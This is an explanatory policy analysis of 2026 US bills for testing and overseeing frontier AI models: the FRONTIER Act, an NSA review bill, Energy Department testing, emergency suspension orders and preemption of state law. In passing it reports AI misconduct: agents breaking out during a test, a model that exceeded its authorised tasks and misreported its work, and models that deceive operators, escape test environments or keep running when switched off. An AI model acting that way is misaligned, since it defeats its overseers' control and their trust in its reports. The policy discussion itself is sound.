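The department would run classified tests and attack the models at least as hard as it expects real jailbreakers to. It would then give the developer a formal report on the risks and recommend ways to contain them. Developers would have to take part in order to release a model, but the bill doesn't require them to pass a test or follow the recommendations, so they could release a model even if the report found serious risks.

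The bill also sets no deadline for the tests. Officials might decide that a developer isn't participating until they have finished testing its model, and a slow test would then delay the launch indefinitely. The department could therefore have a great deal of power over releases or almost none, depending on what it and the courts count as participating.

Hawley and Blumenthal designed the programme partly to find out what a permanent law should contain. The department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including possible licensing, within 360 days and update it every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Officials would also have to develop options for responding if superintelligence seemed likely, and nationalisation is one option named in the bill.

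Collecting the weights of every leading model in one department would create an obvious target for spies. The Energy Department has more experience than most departments in guarding against spies, since its laboratories design American nuclear weapons.

### How the FRONTIER Act changed between June and July

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. The draft also covered jobs, education and cybersecurity. Obernolte and Trahan split it up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). On 23 July, they and four other members introduced the part on dangerous models as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925.

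They made several changes along the way:

- The draft's main duties applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill counts spending on AI as well as revenue, over three years.
- The draft would have given oversight to CAISI, with $300 million over three years, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports. The July bill gives it to a new under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department.
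- Developers would have 72 hours to report a serious incident. The draft allowed 15 days, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).
- Both the audits and the override of state law would have expired after three years under the draft. Neither expires under the July bill.

CAISI's own testing would stay voluntary under a June text from the House Science Committee (2026), which would have the centre's director arrange "voluntary agreements" with developers to evaluate their systems. The committee had approved eleven bills from the original package by September, but none had reached the House floor.

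### What the FRONTIER Act requires

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers of models above 10²⁶ operations into three tiers. All of them must publish a report on each new model by the day of its release, including the results of any risk assessments. "Large" developers, which have taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past three years, must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they do.

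So far this resembles the Illinois law, but the new under secretary would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, which none of the three state laws provides for. If the minimum were strict enough, M's developer could not comply just by choosing a limit of 50 points of uplift and keeping to it.

The top tier covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each must hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to judge whether its safeguards are adequate, including those for models it uses only internally. The verifier must report at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to explain what it will do about any problems, and the verifier has another seven days to decide whether that is enough.

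The under secretary may raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but may not lower them. The ban on lowering the compute threshold is odd, given how quickly training methods improve. If a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations became dangerous in 2029, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

The verifier's standard for "adequate" is also unusual. It asks whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $6 billion a year and adds a 1-in-20 yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm is

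$100 billion × 1/20 = $5 billion

so on a simple reading the model passes. A more useful model would be allowed to be more dangerous. Regulators of airliners don't reason this way, because they set a limit on fatal faults that applies however much people want to fly. A cautious verifier could give extra weight to disasters, and the under secretary could write rules that encourage this, but the bill itself doesn't require it.

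Verifiers would have a strong incentive not to miss a problem. The under secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had pointed out the fault and recommended an adequate remedy. But victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Without that protection, few firms might take the job, since one disaster could bankrupt them. The bill does not give developers the same protection.

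The bill's incident rule is broader than California's. Loss of control counts as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would have had much more trouble arguing that the Hugging Face attack didn't qualify. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, and a company could still dispute whether agents that broke out during a test were ever beyond its control. The 72 hours also start only when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened, so they would not have started while Hugging Face was still trying to find out who had attacked it.

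### The Commerce Secretary's emergency order

The strongest part of the FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, internal use or release if it poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". This roughly means a present or approaching risk that one incident involving the model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The secretary must consult the under secretary but doesn't need the under secretary's agreement.

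The secretary would normally warn the developer first and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step in an emergency. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. If the secretary then made a full written finding, a final order could last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it with a new finding each time. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

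If the secretary serves a provisional order on 10 March, the developer has until 20 March to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the department has until 19 April to decide. The provisional order expires on 24 April, so the secretary must issue a final order by then or stop restricting the model. Except for constitutional claims, a court can't review the case until there is a final order, so the developer could wait about six weeks to go to court. The court could then overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

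In the dispute over Claude Fable 5, these rules would have required the department to describe the danger, state what would end the suspension, and show Anthropic its evidence at a hearing. But the suspension lasted 18 days, so it could have ended before the hearing or any ordinary court review.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That should stop them from using export law to bypass the procedure. But an official could still give a different reason, such as keeping American technology from foreigners, and a developer would then have to persuade a judge that catastrophic risk was the real reason.

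### Review by the NSA

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said the White House's voluntary review "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). He announced the American AI Security Act in September and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican.

The Commerce Department would write the rules, and developers would have to give the NSA access to a model before releasing it or after changing it substantially. They would also have to share information about its training, safety tests and launch plans. The NSA would check whether the model has serious cyber abilities or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to do this, with one possible 30-day extension, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models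 go public*.

MeriTalk reports that a developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This would give the NSA more power than OpenAI wanted for CAISI, whose advice a developer could reject. The NSA would have a veto if it could recommend keeping a model off the market, but a developer would still have a way to launch if the agency could only ask for better filters.

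As with OpenAI's deadline for CAISI, release by default makes the tester's staffing very important. It also gives the NSA a reason to issue cautious recommendations on day 59 if it hasn't finished testing, because it would otherwise lose its chance to issue any.

The reported list of dangers leaves out loss of control, except where it shows up as a cyber threat. A model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which went beyond its authorised tasks and misreported what it had done, might therefore pass. The review also would not cover models that a developer uses only internally.

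### One cyber model under three bills

A hypothetical new model, Z, took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. In its developer's tests, with safeguards off, Z broke into a simulated electricity company in 4 of 10 attempts. The developer is in the FRONTIER Act's top tier and wants to start selling Z on 1 March, with filters that block most requests for help with attacks.

Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, Z's developer would have joined the Energy Department's programme before training began. If the department got the weights, repeated the attack, and reported in February that the filters were easy to beat, the developer would still be allowed to launch on 1 March. If the department were still testing on that date, the developer would have to guess whether it had "participated" yet, and would risk at least $1 million a day if it guessed wrong.

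Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer runs the tests its framework promises, subject to the federal minimum, and publishes the results by 1 March. No outsider has to approve Z before it goes on sale. If the verifier reported in December, its next regular report isn't due until June, but it has continuing access and must report within a week if it concludes that its December verdict no longer holds. The under secretary can order an extra assessment at any time. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend Z for 45 days.

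Four successes in ten wouldn't settle whether the secretary could act, because the test had no filters. The secretary would have to show that somebody could plausibly get past them and cause a disaster on the scale the bill describes. A regional blackout might qualify, but a brief one in a small town probably wouldn't.

Under Gottheimer and Lawler's bill, the developer would have to give Z to the NSA by about 30 January to launch on 1 March, or by the end of December to allow for an extension. If the NSA recommended stronger filters, the developer would generally have to install them before selling Z. If the NSA didn't finish in time, the developer could sell Z unchanged.

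Only the NSA bill guarantees both that outsiders can examine Z before its public release and that their findings matter. The FRONTIER Act would do more after the release, once attackers had found better ways around the filters, because its verifier would keep working and the secretary could act at any time. The two approaches would work fairly well together, although developers would be unlikely to welcome both.

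### The Senate negotiations and Cantwell's principles

In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were working on a bill on the most capable AI models. Thune is the Republican majority leader, Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee, and Klobuchar is a Democrat. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report based on unnamed aides and others close to the talks. The bill would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and developers could challenge that decision in federal court.

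A duty of care could affect testing without requiring specific tests. If Z caused a disaster, a court might ask whether a careful developer would have tested the filters more thoroughly before launch. This would allow testing methods to improve, but developers would learn what the duty required only after something went wrong. The power to block could be used earlier, but the senators hadn't agreed how much of it the government should have.

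Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had no part in those talks. On 7 October she published six principles, described in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Under them, NIST would set standards for frontier models, including open ones, and the government and private groups would test the models continuously. Independent auditors would check compliance. Models that can improve themselves in ways that might bypass safety controls would face closer review.

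Continuous testing would cost more than a single test at launch. Cantwell has not yet decided what would happen after a bad result. An aide mentioned civil or criminal penalties but left enforcement to later negotiations. Earlier in 2026, Cantwell co-sponsored a bill for voluntary testing standards, so her position has changed considerably within a year.

| Proposal | Who tests | Trigger | Deadline | After a bad result | State law |
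|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Energy Department | Steps to train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP | None for the tests | Recommendations; release allowed if the developer takes part | No override |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The developer; licensed verifiers assess the largest firms | Developer's framework; continuing assessment | Outside report at least every six months | Corrective advice; Commerce can suspend a model if the risk is imminent | Overrides duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports |
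| American AI Security Act | NSA | First release or a substantial change | 30 days, plus 30 | Developer must generally follow recommendations before release | Not reported |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | In dispute | Not settled | Not settled | Government could block release; court challenge | Override |
| Cantwell's principles | Government and private testers | Models under NIST standards | Continuous | Not settled | Not reported |

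Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar have gone beyond testing with a bill to ban superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is set up, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill's criteria for superintelligence include speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without permission, and continuing to run when a person tries to switch it off. Testers would still have to decide whether a model met these criteria. Current models arguably show the first two abilities already, so whether the ban would cover them depends on how many of the criteria a model must meet and how strongly.

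### Commerce, the NSA or private testers

The Senate negotiators also disagreed about who should do the testing. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models, while Cruz has spoken of a role for "independent judges".

The Commerce Department has the most relevant experience, thanks to CAISI, but it also promotes American business, which could make it reluctant to stop a successful product. Under the FRONTIER Act, its secretary, a political appointee, would have the final say on emergency orders. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House Democrats have opened an investigation into Secretary Howard Lutnick's decisions on chip exports. House Democrats may therefore hesitate to give him power over emergency orders.

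The NSA knows how foreign governments attack computers and can test a model against methods that no private firm may see, which makes it a good choice for Z. It is less suited to judging a biology trial or whether a model lies to its users. The agency also breaks into foreign networks, so it would have its own uses for a model that finds secret flaws, and its interest in keeping a flaw secret could conflict with the public's interest in having it fixed. Outsiders would probably learn little about how it reached its verdicts.

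Private verifiers can specialise and hire at market rates, and if one does poor work, the government can license another. But they still depend on fees from developers. The July bill would partly address this by requiring verifiers to show their independence and disclose their funding. It would also require Congress's auditors to report every year on whether there are enough verifiers. The bill does less to address Gottheimer's objection, because a licence to verify does not include a security clearance.

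One of Cantwell's aides suggested dividing the testing by type of danger. Government experts would test for help with biological or nuclear weapons, and private groups might test whether agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. This seems the most sensible approach because the two kinds of testing require different knowledge. Someone would still need to combine the findings, because an agent that both deceives its operators and writes effective attacks is more dangerous than either result alone would suggest.

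A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let another department, Homeland Security, order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous model, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would reserve emergency restrictions to Commerce unless a later law expressly referred to the act, so the two bills would conflict if both passed as written.

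### Should a federal law override the states?

Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, has caused at least as much disagreement as testing. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. When Obernolte and Trahan proposed a three-year override in June 2026, industry groups supported their draft, but unions and consumer groups objected. Brad Carson of ARI called preemption a "generational mistake". The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026).

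The sponsors want one national standard. Their colleague Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" could cause the United States to fall behind China, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Only three states have frontier safety laws so far, and those laws are very similar. But more are likely, and a developer can't easily train a separate model for each state.

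Opponents worry that a weak federal law would stop states from passing stronger ones. Carson argued that it would make today's minimum requirements the most a state could demand. A state can also correct a mistake sooner than Congress can.

The July text bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers about the disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets of this ban. In exchange, state attorneys general could receive the federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules.

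The bill could leave a gap because the override would take effect immediately, while large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and have their first audits. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, a developer could argue that California could no longer enforce its framework law and that the federal duty didn't begin until July 2028. A judge might reject this argument by reading "new" to exclude laws already in force, but that reading would defeat the sponsors' stated purpose. Adding one sentence to delay the override would close the gap.

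The text may also leave states more room to block the release of models than to require disclosure. A ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, like the one New York's governor removed, isn't clearly a rule about disclosures, audits or incident reports. States might therefore lose the modest laws they have but keep the right to pass the much stronger one they have so far rejected. The sponsors are unlikely to have wanted that, and courts might not accept this reading.

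Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that by November Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only less strict state laws. Her version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she was considering going ahead without him.

The "less strict" standard may be hard to apply. The July bill sets the same deadline for incident reports as New York and a stricter one than California. It would also cover a company that had spent $2 billion on AI but had only $60 million in revenue, far below the states' revenue threshold. A company with revenue above that threshold but only $900 million in AI spending over three years would be exempt from the main federal duties but not the state ones. Courts would have to compare the laws clause by clause, and developers would still face several sets of rules. These burdens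 follow from letting states go further, and they seem bearable for a handful of very rich companies.

### The Congress that opens in January 2027

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. From January they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a hearing. Cantwell is in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, which would give her principles a much better chance than they had in October. The new House members include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and wants federal safety standards with independent verification.

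Bills that haven't passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December. On 4 December AP found no clear consensus on which ideas would make it into a final law, and none on preemption.

The election also left Trump in the White House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans even if they all agreed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate:

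290 − 259 = 31 House Republicans, and 67 − 56 = 11 Senate Republicans

It would be hard to turn that many Republicans against their own president. Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry, and AP's summary of the White House's March proposals for AI legislation mentions children, electricity prices and copyright but not model testing. But his September accord left open the possibility of a later law.

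Republicans Hawley, Lawler, Moran and Obernolte have each backed a bill that would give the government new power over frontier models. But they want different agencies in charge, and the choice of agency affects which committees are involved. Gottheimer's bill went to the Intelligence Committee as well as Energy and Commerce. Some Democrats have suggested a special committee on AI to avoid dividing bills this way, but incoming chairs were already lobbying against it in November to protect their own authority.

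Gottheimer would start with national security and critical infrastructure, where he thinks Congress could act early. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, expects the quickest progress on disclosure and outside audits, because both the large developers and the safety groups already support them. Trump would probably be more willing to sign such a bill than one that let officials block a release. But the developers also want to be free of state laws, and Democrats, who have just won six more governorships, have less reason than before to agree to that.
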